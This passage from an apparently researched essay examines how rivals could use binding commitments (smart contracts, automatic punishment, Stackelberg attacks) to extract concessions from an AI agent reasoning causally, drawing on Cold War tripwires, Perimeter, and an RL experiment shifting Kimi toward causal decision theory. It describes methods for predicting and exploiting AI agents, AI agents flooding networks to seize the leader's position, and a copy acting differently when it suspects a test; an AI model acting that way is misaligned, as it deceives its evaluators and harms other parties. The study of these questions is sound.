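Without commitments, the rival goes right and the AI goes left, which suits the AI and the bystander best. If the rival can commit first and the AI second, the rival binds itself to go left unless the AI commits to going right. The AI knows that if the rival went left, the bystander would go right and leave the AI with its worst outcome, so the AI commits to going right.

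If the bystander can commit before the rival and the AI do, it can protect the AI by committing to go left if the rival makes that threat. Refusing then gets the AI its second-best outcome, which is better than giving in, so the threat no longer works. If the bystander commits last, it can't help. Once the AI has refused, the bystander can choose the ending, and it prefers to go right. The AI foresees this and gives in. An owner or regulator that wants to protect an AI from threats may therefore have to commit before the rival does.

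### Stackelberg resilience

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting its players commit, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. A game is *k*-resilient if this holds whenever any *k* of the players can commit. The coin game isn't even 1-resilient, because player 1 can take the coin with a single commitment.

Resilience is easy to check in two-player games with perfect information, where each player sees all earlier moves. One runs the algorithm twice, once with each player as the first committer, and compares the results with ordinary play. With more than two players, even deciding whether a single committer could change the outcome is NP-hard. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

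Landis and Schwartzbach tested the idea on two published escrow mechanisms, which hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. In the first, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item, and both sides pay a deposit. The buyer can accept what arrives or dispute it, in which case the program checks it against the fingerprint and whoever was in the wrong loses their deposit. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer and 40 to the seller, the price is 60 and each deposit is 20.

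| | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Right item, buyer accepts** | 20 | 40 |
| **Right item, buyer disputes** | 20 | 20 |
| **Wrong item, buyer accepts** | 60 | −60 |
| **Wrong item, buyer disputes** | −20 | 0 |

Without commitments the trade goes through honestly. But if the seller commits first and the buyer second, the seller can bind itself to send the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. The buyer would rather have 20 than 0, so it complies and loses its deposit. This is the third step of the algorithm at work. (With these numbers the threat would fail if the deposit were above 40, but the full version of the mechanism offers the seller another threat that works whatever the deposit.)

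The seller gains nothing from this, since it gets 20 either way. Landis and Schwartzbach count it as an attack only because they assume that players are "weakly malicious" and will harm someone else if they lose nothing by it. A seller without this malice has no reason to attack, so the example is better evidence that a buyer can be harmed than that a seller can profit.

In the second mechanism, an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes settles any dispute that the seller contests. The seller no longer wants to provoke a false dispute, because the judge might rule against it. The threat to withhold the item also becomes too weak to force such a dispute. Landis and Schwartzbach found that the trade stays honest whichever party commits first.

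They also proved that a resilient game stays resilient when fewer players can commit. A resilient game has to withstand every order of commitment, including those in which a defender like the bystander above commits last and can't help, so taking away that defender's power to commit doesn't make the game vulnerable. The reverse doesn't hold, because the first escrow mechanism is resilient when only one side can commit, whichever side it is, but fails when both can.

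So the attack depends on the *buyer's* ability to commit. Because the seller has to send the item before the buyer responds, it can make a threat only by demanding a commitment in advance. Schelling had noticed that a threatener who must move first can still demand that the other side promise how it will behave, and that being unable to make an enforceable promise can protect a person from extortion. The secret ballot protects voters in this way, because nobody can check how they voted. Giving a causal AI the power to bind itself visibly may likewise expose it to threats that would not otherwise work.

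### Smart contracts as commitment devices

Smart contracts suit these schemes because anyone can read them and they can hold money. A rival can demand that the AI deploy one particular contract and check whether it has. The rival's contract therefore doesn't have to analyse the AI's, which matters because no general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do.

*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how this could work in an auction. Suppose three buyers each want one of two identical items, which they value at 6, 8 and 10, and winners pay their own bids. Normally the buyers with the two highest valuations each bid just over 6 and gain about 2 and 4. Now suppose the buyer with the highest valuation first commits to bid almost nothing if the others commit to bidding even less, and to bid as usual otherwise.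 If they comply, it is sure of an item, and the other two have an even chance of getting the second one almost free. On average this is worth about 3 and 4 to them, compared with 0 and 2 in the normal auction, so they agree. The auctioneer's revenue falls from about 12 to nearly nothing.

The punishment in this scheme is only the ordinary bid, so in Schelling's terms it is closer to a warning than a threat. The commitment mainly organises the buyers against the auctioneer, so a causal AI running an auction could lose from a commitment not addressed to it. The attack fails if the buyers' valuations are too far apart, although the leader can sometimes win over the keenest buyers by promising them free items. Landis and Schwartzbach add that reputation or staked money could replace the blockchain, and that such attacks may help predict how advanced AI systems with internet access will behave.

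Real commitment devices are less reliable than the ones in the model. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that whoever arranges the transactions on a blockchain can read other people's commitments and insert their own first. The parties can therefore compete over the order of commitments, which is fixed in the model. Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to try to secure the leader's position, for instance by flooding a network so that other agents' commitments don't get through.

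An AI could in principle use cryptography to prove that it is running the program it has committed to. In 2023, doing so made even GPT-2, a small language model, run 10 to 20 times slower. Most systems instead monitor for violations and punish them afterwards, which works badly if the gain from a single violation outweighs the punishment. Sun and colleagues cite incidents in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

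Software removes the weakness that Myerson described in ordinary threats. Schelling advised threateners to leave themselves as little discretion as possible, and a program has none. But he also observed that a threat must depend on visible acts, and a program can respond only to what it can check. The second escrow mechanism needs a judge because it has to handle goods that a program can't inspect.

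### Which dealings are open to extraction

Landis and Schwartzbach observe that for an attack to be worthwhile, the threatener needs a threat it can reach and an outcome it prefers to the ordinary one. If everyone's favourite outcome is the one they would reach anyway, nobody has a reason to threaten. Otherwise, a causal AI's exposure depends largely on the worst outcome its rival can bring about, because the rival can demand only outcomes that the AI prefers to that one. In the proposal example, an AI with a fallback worth 30 would refuse to hand over 75. A firm that controls an AI's only source of computing power can therefore threaten it with far more than an easily replaced supplier can.

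According to Schelling, the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it, since a threat can't deter what has already happened. An AI is therefore exposed in a deal while it still has choices to make, and safe in that deal once it has delivered its goods and received payment. The AI's owner could use the algorithm to check a simple two-party deal for openings before letting the AI enter it. No such quick check is available for a market with many participants and hidden moves.

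All these results assume that players are subgame-perfect and that commitments are perfectly binding and visible to everyone. A causal AI may fit the first assumption well, but a rival that misjudges the AI's payoffs can still demand too much and then have to act on a threat it never expected to carry out.

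## Tripwire forces and doomsday devices

For much of the Cold War, the United States promised to defend places that it might not have wanted to defend once the fighting started. If a Soviet army had taken West Berlin, an American president would have had good reasons to give up the city and spare his own country a nuclear war. Soviet leaders could see this too, so strategists looked for ways to make the promise believable. Two of their ideas closely resemble the commitments in the standard example. A tripwire force is a group of troops too small to stop an attack, stationed where an attacker would have to kill them. A doomsday device is a machine that retaliates without a human decision. Governments used tripwire forces widely but mostly did not build doomsday devices.

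### The garrison in West Berlin

West Berlin lay well inside East Germany, and the Western troops there could not have held it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling asked what 7,000 American soldiers, or 12,000 Allied ones, could do against the Red Army. "Bluntly, they can die," he answered. Their deaths would make it hard for the United States to back down, so the Soviet Union could not take the city without risking a much larger war.

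Schelling borrowed an idea from accident law to explain why this helps. Often one party can still avert a collision after the other no longer can, and the law holds the party with this "last clear chance" responsible. In strategy, if both sides dread the collision, the advantage often goes to the side that can no longer prevent it. The garrison put the United States in that position, because American soldiers were already there and Moscow had to decide whether to start a war.

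A tripwire doesn't have to make war certain. Suppose an attacker would gain G by taking the city unopposed, and lose L if a wider war followed. An attacker that reasons causally goes ahead only if it thinks the chance of war is below

G / (G + L)

If the attacker would gain 10 from taking the city and lose 100 in a war, attacking is not worthwhile once the chance of war exceeds about 9 per cent. A garrison that raises that chance from 5 to 15 per cent is therefore enough to deter the attack, even though the defender would still probably back down.

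The causal AI's choice in the standard example has the same form, but its threshold is the 83 per cent found earlier, because it could gain 25 units by holding out and lose only 5. So a fairly doubtful commitment can deter an attack that might end in nuclear war, but a rival that wants 75 of the 100 units has to make the AI nearly sure that its commitment is real.

Schelling thought the Berlin commitment was strong partly because the western sector was a clearly defined piece of ground with Western troops on it. The West's commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer, so when the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could decide that they had no obligation to use force against it. Schelling suspected that a clear obligation to knock the wall down might have prevented it. The Soviet Union had also put pressure on the roads into the city. *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959*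 (George and Smoke, 1974) describes a November 1958 speech in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said it was time for East Germany to control access to Berlin, which implied a new blockade. Neither move required anyone to shoot at the garrison. A causal AI would look for gaps like these, as will any opponent that calculates well.

A commitment can bind an ally as well as the party that makes it. The Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island near the mainland that would have been very hard to evacuate under fire. If the Communists attacked, he would have to fight and the United States would probably have to help him, although Schelling thought Washington might have preferred to have no commitment there.

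### Do small forces deter?

Archives opened since Schelling wrote suggest that tripwires deter less well than he thought. In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) argue that small deployments add little to deterrence. The deaths of a few soldiers may not bring their government into a war. Even if they did, an attacker may hope to seize territory before help arrives, which strategists call a fait accompli. The defender would then have to decide whether to fight a long war to reverse the result. Larger forces can deter by making a fait accompli harder to achieve.

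Their main evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained, a force that American officials privately called a "trip-wire". In April 1950 Kim persuaded Stalin that the war would be over in days, and Stalin approved the invasion. He told Kim that the Americans should not have "time to come to their senses".

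The United States then sent an army anyway. Washington turned out to be willing to resist the attack, but the small force had failed to deter it because Stalin was counting on a quick victory.

But we can't isolate the effect of troop numbers from two years of Korean history. Between Kim's two requests, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists won the Chinese civil war. Reiter and Poast don't claim that the withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion. They do argue against one rival explanation, that Stalin attacked because Secretary of State Dean Acheson had left South Korea outside the American defence perimeter in a speech of January 1950. In documents released since, Soviet and Chinese officials dismissed the speech as a smokescreen, and Stalin still worried about American intervention after it.

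Reiter and Poast's other case is a counterfactual in which Britain has troops in Belgium in 1914. Germany's war plan depended on crossing Belgium quickly, and the fortress city of Liège stood in the way. The Belgian chief of staff thought its defence needed 60,000 troops, but only 25,000 were there when the Germans attacked. German generals expected Britain to enter the war eventually, but too late to matter. A handful of British soldiers would therefore not have changed their expectations, whereas a larger force might have ruined their timetable. This argument relies on what the generals thought. Germany's civilian leaders had more hope of British neutrality, so someone who gives their views more weight would think a token force more likely to have deterred Germany.

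Berlin is the standard example of a successful tripwire, but according to Reiter and Poast, the archives indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade the western sector. East German and Soviet leaders discussed refugees, recognition of East Germany and closing off access, but not an invasion, even as a contingency. A defender of Schelling can reply that a successful deterrent would leave the same kind of archive, because nobody in Moscow would have bothered to plan an invasion if everyone there took it for granted that seizing the city meant war. Since the documents fit both explanations, the peace in Berlin is weak evidence that tripwires work, and it doesn't show that they fail.

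Slack is more favourable to small forces, arguing in a 2018 dissertation that researchers have underestimated their political power, and setting out conditions under which a small deployment ties a government's hands and deters a conventional attack. By contrast, Reiter argues in *Untied Hands* (2025) that states generally don't tie their hands to make threats more effective, because they want to stay out of the wrong war. He says this helps explain why crises almost never escalate into wars that nobody intended.

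If Reiter is right, states often give up the bargaining advantage that commitment theory says they should want. But Schelling wrote that when the US administration asked Congress for authority to keep divisions in Europe in peacetime, it explicitly argued that their presence would leave Moscow in no doubt that an attack would automatically involve the United States.

NATO has faced the same question in the Baltic states. As of 2021 it kept a battle group of about 1,200 troops in each of them. A 2016 war game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that Russian forces could reach the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours. Reiter and Poast thought this weakness invited a fait accompli. Ward, a political scientist who studies tripwires, reports that officials and academics at a later workshop on the region also doubted that a tripwire would be enough. In 2025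 Germany formally set up a brigade in Lithuania, which it plans to expand to about 5,000 people by 2027. A force of that size can do some fighting itself, so its value depends less on whether its losses would bring others into the war.

### Soldiers' deaths and public opinion

A tripwire is supposed to bind a government by making it very damaging to stay out of a conflict after its soldiers have died. American governments have sometimes stayed out or left anyway. Reiter and Poast point to October 1941, when attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The United States also eventually withdrew its forces from Beirut and Mogadishu after American peacekeepers died there in 1983 and 1993, respectively.

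Ward and a colleague, Paul Musgrave, tested the public's reaction more directly. In an experiment they described in *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018), they showed 1,200 people, recruited online, five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They varied 15 features at random to estimate how much each one changed support for American intervention.

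| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Approximate change in support |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim country | No US troops | +3 points |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | No US troops | +3 points |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 points |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 points |
| Success unlikely | Almost certain success | −15 points |
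| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 points |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 points |

A few thousand troops had about the same effect as tens of thousands. That fits Schelling's idea that a tripwire doesn't depend on its size to work, but the effect was small in both cases. Respondents cared much more about whether the war could be won and how many Americans would die. An attacker who can make a rescue look bloody may therefore more than offset the garrison's effect.

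Nobody in these scenarios had attacked the American troops, so the experiment measured the effect of their presence, not of their deaths. In *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), Musgrave and Ward ran two further experiments in which the troops were attacked. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and respondents seemed to be motivated more by revenge than by concern for America's reputation. Musgrave and Ward concluded in *The tripwire effect* (2023) that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

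Some earlier surveys had found a larger effect. Reiter and Poast cite work by Michael Tomz in which respondents read about an American president who threatened to push out an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved of him more if they had also read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. That scenario includes a broken threat, but stationing a garrison is arguably a threat of the same sort.

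Even a small effect on opinion might be enough, though. With the numbers used above for Berlin, Soviet planners only had to think a war was more than 9 per cent likely, not that Americans would demand one. Fighting can also spread without public pressure. Schelling described the threat in Berlin as one of starting a process that might quickly get out of hand, with local commanders responding to each other's moves. Surveys of people at home can't measure that risk. They are better evidence against the claim that soldiers' deaths would *guarantee* a larger war. A rival would need to prove roughly that claim to a causal AI that loses only 5 units by calling the rival's bluff.

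### Kahn's doomsday machine

After soldiers in a tripwire force die, a president still has to decide how to respond, and governments have sometimes tried to limit that kind of choice. Schelling cites a Norwegian directive of 1949 that told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly "automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated the word.

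Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took this idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, that could destroy all human life. It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer and to sensors across the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set it off. Because the American president would have nothing to decide, no Soviet leader could hope that he would lose his nerve.

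Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. His doomsday machine did well by every standard except control. He rejected it because, if deterrence failed, it would kill far too many people and no one could intervene. Human control wouldn't have satisfied him either, because he doubted that any country would spend billions to give a few people that power over the world. He also considered a version tied to a published list of forbidden Soviet acts, but the first disagreement about what the list meant could end the world.

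Schelling wrote that such a threat might still make sense if the Soviet leaders understood the rules, could control themselves and would not destroy their own country out of obstinacy. The United States could then threaten anything it liked, and if it made its response unavoidable, it would never have to carry out the threat. A causal AI isn't obstinate in this sense, so it is close to the opponent Schelling had in mind. But he added that a threat can't work on someone who doesn't hear it, can't understand it or can't control himself. Even an AI that chose sensibly could misread the trigger or lose control of a process it had started.

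The danger of a false alarm grows over time for a defender, because a machine that protects a border has to stay on indefinitely. If it had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal false alarm each year, the chance of at least one over thirty years would be about 26 per cent. A rival making a single demand of an AI needs its device only until the deal closes, so it may find automatic punishment more tempting than Kahn did.

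### Perimeter

The Soviet Union began work in the 1970s on a related system called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on Valery Yarynich, a former officer in the Soviet missile forces who had worked on it. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but decided against it.

In a crisis the leadership could activate Perimeter, giving advance permission to retaliate. Sensors monitored for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether its links to the high command still worked. Once the leadership had given permission, the decision fell to a few duty officers in a hardened bunker if the sensors had detected explosions and the links had failed. The officers could launch special command rockets, which would fly across the country and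 broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

People therefore decided whether to activate the system and whether to launch the command rockets. The system automatically detected explosions, checked the links and relayed orders to the missiles. No one can know whether officers in that bunker would have held back. Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from interviews, since official documents remain secret.

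Moscow also kept the system secret. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described it publicly only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. American leaders who didn't know about Perimeter couldn't have been deterred by it from striking first. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) had already made the same point about a fictional Soviet doomsday machine. Similarly, a rival that bound itself with private code wouldn't influence a causal AI that didn't know about the commitment.

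Yarynich gave another reason for building Perimeter. A leader who received an uncertain warning of attack might feel he had to launch at once or lose the chance. With Perimeter on, he could wait, because retaliation could still follow if he was killed. This works even if nobody abroad knows about the system. If that was the main purpose, Perimeter is a poor test of whether commitments influence opponents, but it does show that a government with a strong interest in retaliation chose to keep people in the final decision.

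### Deterrence and compellence

Most of these forces and machines protected something their side already had. Schelling called this deterrence, a threat that keeps an opponent from starting something. He coined "compellence" for a threat that makes an opponent do something, and thought it was usually harder. For example, a driver can block a road by parking across it and waiting, but to make a parked car move by threatening to ram it, he has to drive too fast to stop while still leaving the other driver time to move.

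Compellence needs a deadline, and the opponent has to know how far to retreat. Often the punishment has to start before the opponent gives in and continue until then, so the side making the threat must be able to bear the punishment too. A deterrent threat can be far out of proportion, because nobody carries it out if it works.

A rival can use commitment to take new resources from a causal AI more easily than resources the AI already holds. The aim is compellence in both cases, since the rival wants the AI to end up with 25 units of computing capacity instead of 50. If the AI already controlled its 50 units, the rival would face all the difficulties of compellence that Schelling describes. But in the standard example nobody holds the 100 units yet, and both sides have to agree before either can use them. The rival only has to name a figure and keep refusing anything less. Like the parked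 driver, it can wait and leave the AI the last clear chance to avoid deadlock.

A rival can sometimes get the same advantage against an AI's existing holdings by withholding something the AI needs. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied wishes and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle, the French leader, that the French army would receive no more American supplies until the troops left. The French depended on those supplies, so they withdrew, and no shots were fired that might have started a fight between allies.

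The promise to spare a victim who complies is also harder to make believable in compellence than in deterrence. A deterrer demonstrates it every day that it holds its fire, but someone who demands a retreat of one mile can less easily show that he won't demand a second. Suppose the AI expects that if it accepts 25 units, the rival will later take another 10. The AI then refuses, because accepting would leave it with 15 and conflict gives it 20. A rival known for making further demands could therefore fail against a causal AI even if its first commitment was perfectly firm.

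### How far the Cold War cases apply to AI systems

People often don't respond to threats as the theory says they should. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, observe that threats and force ought to weaken a target's resolve by raising its expected costs, but often seem to strengthen it. They explain this through reputation and honour, and their survey experiments found that the use of force can indeed raise resolve. A causal AI could care about reputation too, if yielding now would bring it more demands later. But an AI with no sense of honour would lack one of the reasons people have for fighting back. Threats that failed because they angered people are therefore weak evidence that similar threats would fail against such an AI. (How current language models respond to pressure is a separate matter, which researchers have begun to study in simulated crises.)

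Doubts about the side making the commitment apply much more readily to bargaining with an AI. The leaders of a state or firm can still change their minds, find a loophole or decide that the fight isn't worth it. The AI can read the same history as anyone else and lower its estimate of *p*, the chance that the commitment is real. The state or firm could reduce those doubts by handing the decision to software that the AI can inspect, but it would then face Kahn's problem of being unable to stop the punishment after a mistake.

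A commitment can also fail against an opponent that calculates carefully. In Reiter and Poast's account, Stalin behaved over Korea much as a causal AI would. He asked about troop numbers, refused to approve the invasion when the odds looked poor, and approved it once they improved. But he misjudged how much the Americans could do in time. A causal AI would make the same kind of mistake if it mistook a real commitment for a bluff.

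## How a rival could know that an AI reasons causally

In the standard example, a rival that mistakes a stubborn AI for a causal one ends up with 20 units instead of 50, so it has to work out how sure it must be before it commits. Let q be the probability, in the rival's judgement, that the AI is causal, and suppose that a causal AI accepts the demand while any other kind refuses. Committing is then worth 75q + 20(1 − q), which is more than 50 when

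q > 30/55

or about 55 per cent. The 30 is what the rival loses if it is wrong, and the 55 is that loss plus the 25 it gains if it is right.

A rival needs to be more confident that the AI is causal when it makes a smaller demand, as long as the other kinds of AI turn down anything that leaves them with less than 50. A rival that demands 60 gains only 10 if it is right and still loses 30 if it is wrong, so it has to be 75 per cent sure. The rival also needs more confidence if a causal AI might overlook or disbelieve the commitment. If that would happen one time in ten, a rival that demands 75 has to be about 61 per cent sure that the AI is causal.

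A rival that thinks the AI is as likely to reason causally as not won't commit, and gets 50. If it could find out for certain which kind of AI it faced, it would demand 75 from a causal one and settle for 50 with any other, for an average of 62.5. Finding out is therefore worth up to 12.5 units to the rival.

### Published designs and known habits

If a planning program works out the causal consequences of each option and picks the best, a rival could learn this from its design documents alone. But developers don't write a decision theory into a language model. The model's way of choosing comes from its training, and even its developers have to test it to learn how it chooses.

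A rival can also learn from experience, as human drivers have done with self-driving cars. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) cites reports of people bullying timid ones. Drivers who know that a type of car rarely takes risks may cut it off or deny it right of way. They can learn this by reading about the cars or, because cars of one type drive alike, by meeting others of that type on the road. Similarly, a rival that has bargained with one copy of a widely sold AI knows something about every other copy.

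### Running a copy

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) that if a program always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who knows its source code can predict its behaviour perfectly. Language models usually include some randomness. Bell and colleagues note that reading an AI's exact probabilities off its code may not be feasible, but an observer can always estimate them by sampling.

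A rival with a copy of the AI can estimate how often it accepts a demand without knowing why it accepts. Suppose the rival shows the copy the demand for 75 a hundred times, and it accepts 70 times. The standard error of that estimate is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate is very probably above the 55 per cent that the rival needs.

However, the copy must be in the same position as the real AI. An owner can give its negotiator private instructions or extra training that a public version lacks. The copy may also suspect that it is being tested. Suppose it cares about what the real AI ends up with, and the rival will commit only if the copy accepts. Refusing raises the real AI's share from 25 to 50 if the AI deciding is the copy, but loses 5 if it is the real AI. A causal AI that can't tell which it is should therefore refuse if it thinks the chance that it is the copy is more than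 1 in 6. The rival would then wrongly conclude that the AI always refuses.

### Profiting from prediction alone

A good predictor can make money from an AI that reasons causally without committing to any demand. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller with two closed boxes, each priced at $1. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to take, and both believe that her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes therefore contains $3 only a quarter of the time. On average, the box is worth 75 cents and the buyer loses 25 cents.

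A causal AI buys a box anyway. Its choice can't change what is inside, and at least one box must contain money because the seller expected it to take at most one. So at least one box has a 50% or better chance of holding $3, which makes it worth $1.50 or more on average. After paying, the AI treats its choice as evidence of what the seller predicted and regrets the purchase.

Evidential decision theory avoids this loss. It rates each act by the results to expect given that the agent chose it, so an evidential AI takes the sign into account beforehand and buys neither box.

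The seller can profit even if she predicts the AI's choice correctly only 55 per cent of the time, by putting $2.10 instead of $3 in a box. The causal AI still expects to gain at least 5 cents by buying, and she still makes about 5 cents per sale on average. The AI could protect itself by tossing a coin that she can't predict, but ordinary causal decision theory never gives it a positive reason to do so. If she can see that it is tossing a coin, she can also leave both boxes empty.

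In another version, the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The AI knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays. It then loses 20 cents for certain, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

Defenders of causal decision theory can argue that a true causal reasoner would be too unpredictable for the scheme to work, that such cases are irrelevant to judging the theory, or that buying the box is acceptable. Whether or not these replies succeed, a seller who can predict the AI has a reason to set up the sale.

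The boxes could also serve as a test, because a buyer that takes one reveals how it reasons, and the sale covers the cost of the test. But a refusal doesn't show how the AI would respond to a commitment that it can see. An evidential AI turns down the boxes, yet it would accept 25 units from a rival that has visibly bound itself. Once the AI knows about the commitment, refusing is no longer evidence that the rival held back, and 25 is better than 20. A rival can therefore gain by committing first against evidential AIs as well as causal ones. A rival that counts only the causal ones will underestimate its chance of success.

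### What training rewards

A rival with no access to the AI might still infer how it reasons from the way its developer trained it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring high rewards. Bell and colleagues asked where this process ends up if the rewards depend on both the action the program takes and its policy, meaning the probability that it takes each action.

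Their version of Newcomb's problem shows the difficulty. Let p be the probability that the learner takes one box, which the predictor knows. The rewards work out on average as follows:

- taking one box earns 10p
- taking both boxes earns 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5p

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But suppose the learner takes one box 90 per cent of the time. One-boxing then earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 14, so the learner learns to take both boxes more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often and both rewards fall, but two-boxing always earns 5 more than one-boxing. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5.

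Bell and colleagues proved that a learner that estimates the value of each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided its estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the actions it rates highest. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available, given that the learner is following that policy. In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is ratifiable, but always taking one box is not. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both players following it is a Nash equilibrium.

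The result limits which policies a learner can settle on, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will settle. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects to find the traveller. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest can't settle on that policy, so it never settles. The result also weakens if the learner stops exploring, because a learner that never tries taking both boxes may keep taking one forever.

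Training could make an AI give in to commitments by the same process. Suppose an AI learns by bargaining with rivals that usually commit to 75 only if they know that it tends to accept. If it always refused, it would nearly always get 50. But each time it faces a commitment, accepting earns 25 and refusing earns 20. Training therefore makes the AI more likely to accept, which leads more rivals to commit, and the AI may end up with 25 in every deal. An AI that refused from the start could avoid this if no rival ever committed against it, because it would never have the chance to learn that accepting earns more.

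### The Kimi experiment

Bell and colleagues' result is about how a program acts. In August 2026, researchers tested whether this kind of training also changes which decision theory a language model endorses. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports the results for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Kimi played a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. In one of the 32 prompts, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold or slash their price, and Kimi is told that the other stallholder is the same model reading the same sheet. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "twin" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

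A causal reasoner defects, because defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does. An evidential reasoner may cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice, and 1 point each is better than nothing. (An evidential reasoner that already knew exactly how often it cooperates would defect too, since its choice would tell it nothing new about the copy. So defection alone doesn't prove that an AI is causal.)

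The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and graded each answer by the points it would earn, on average, against the other 15. Training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. In a large group in which 90 per cent cooperate, a cooperator averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 points and a defector averages 1.8. The group's average is 0.9, so training makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely. This continues even as the group's average falls, because the grading takes the other answers as given.

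Training converged after 70 steps. The researchers then asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory it thought was correct. It named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before.

Kimi was also given the 130 questions about attitudes in DTBench, a benchmark on decision theory. Each answer can agree with causal theory, evidential theory, both or neither. After training, 24 answers had moved from purely evidential to purely causal, and 2 had moved the other way, a net shift of about 32 per cent of the purely evidential answers. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors or several parties, and 3 were abstract, so the change extended well beyond the game used in training.

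Even after training, however, Kimi's answers did not consistently favour causal theory. One DTBench question mentions a survey of LessWrong, an online forum where most users favour taking one box, and requires the model to pick the theory it agrees with more. Kimi picked causal theory 12 per cent of the time before training and 25 per cent after. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 after. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it never answered yes, before or after training.

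The researchers stress that they showed only that the effect is possible. They used a very simple environment and designed the experiment so that they could observe the effect with few resources. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games like these. More general training among several AIs might have the same effect, but perhaps much more weakly, and further training might easily reverse it. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

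According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Alex Mallen argued in 2026 that training is likely to have this effect on reward-seeking models, which choose whatever they expect to earn a high reward in the current task. This fits Bell and colleagues' result, because if the training process holds the other copies' behaviour fixed when it assigns credit, a reward-seeking model does best by holding it fixed too.

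Training would instead strengthen cooperation if developers gave all the copies the team's total score, because two cooperators would score higher than any other pair. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) showed that if an overseer scores an AI's actions by their expected value, the AI's behaviour may follow either its own decision theory or the overseer's, depending on the situation. A commenter on *Language models can be utility maximising agents* observed that a model seems to be an evidential agent if it learns to predict how well things turn out after each action and then picks the action with the best prediction.

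A rival that knew only that a company had used reinforcement learning would know little about whether the AI reasons causally. It would also need to know who the AI trained against, how the company scored it, and what training came afterwards.

### What models say about decision theory

Asking the AI takes much less effort. In *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal survey from early 2026, a blogger put Newcomb's problem to seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven chose one box, which seems to rule out causal reasoning, but DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both when the blogger asked whether the models would change their answer if the opaque box held $1,001 instead of $1,000,000.

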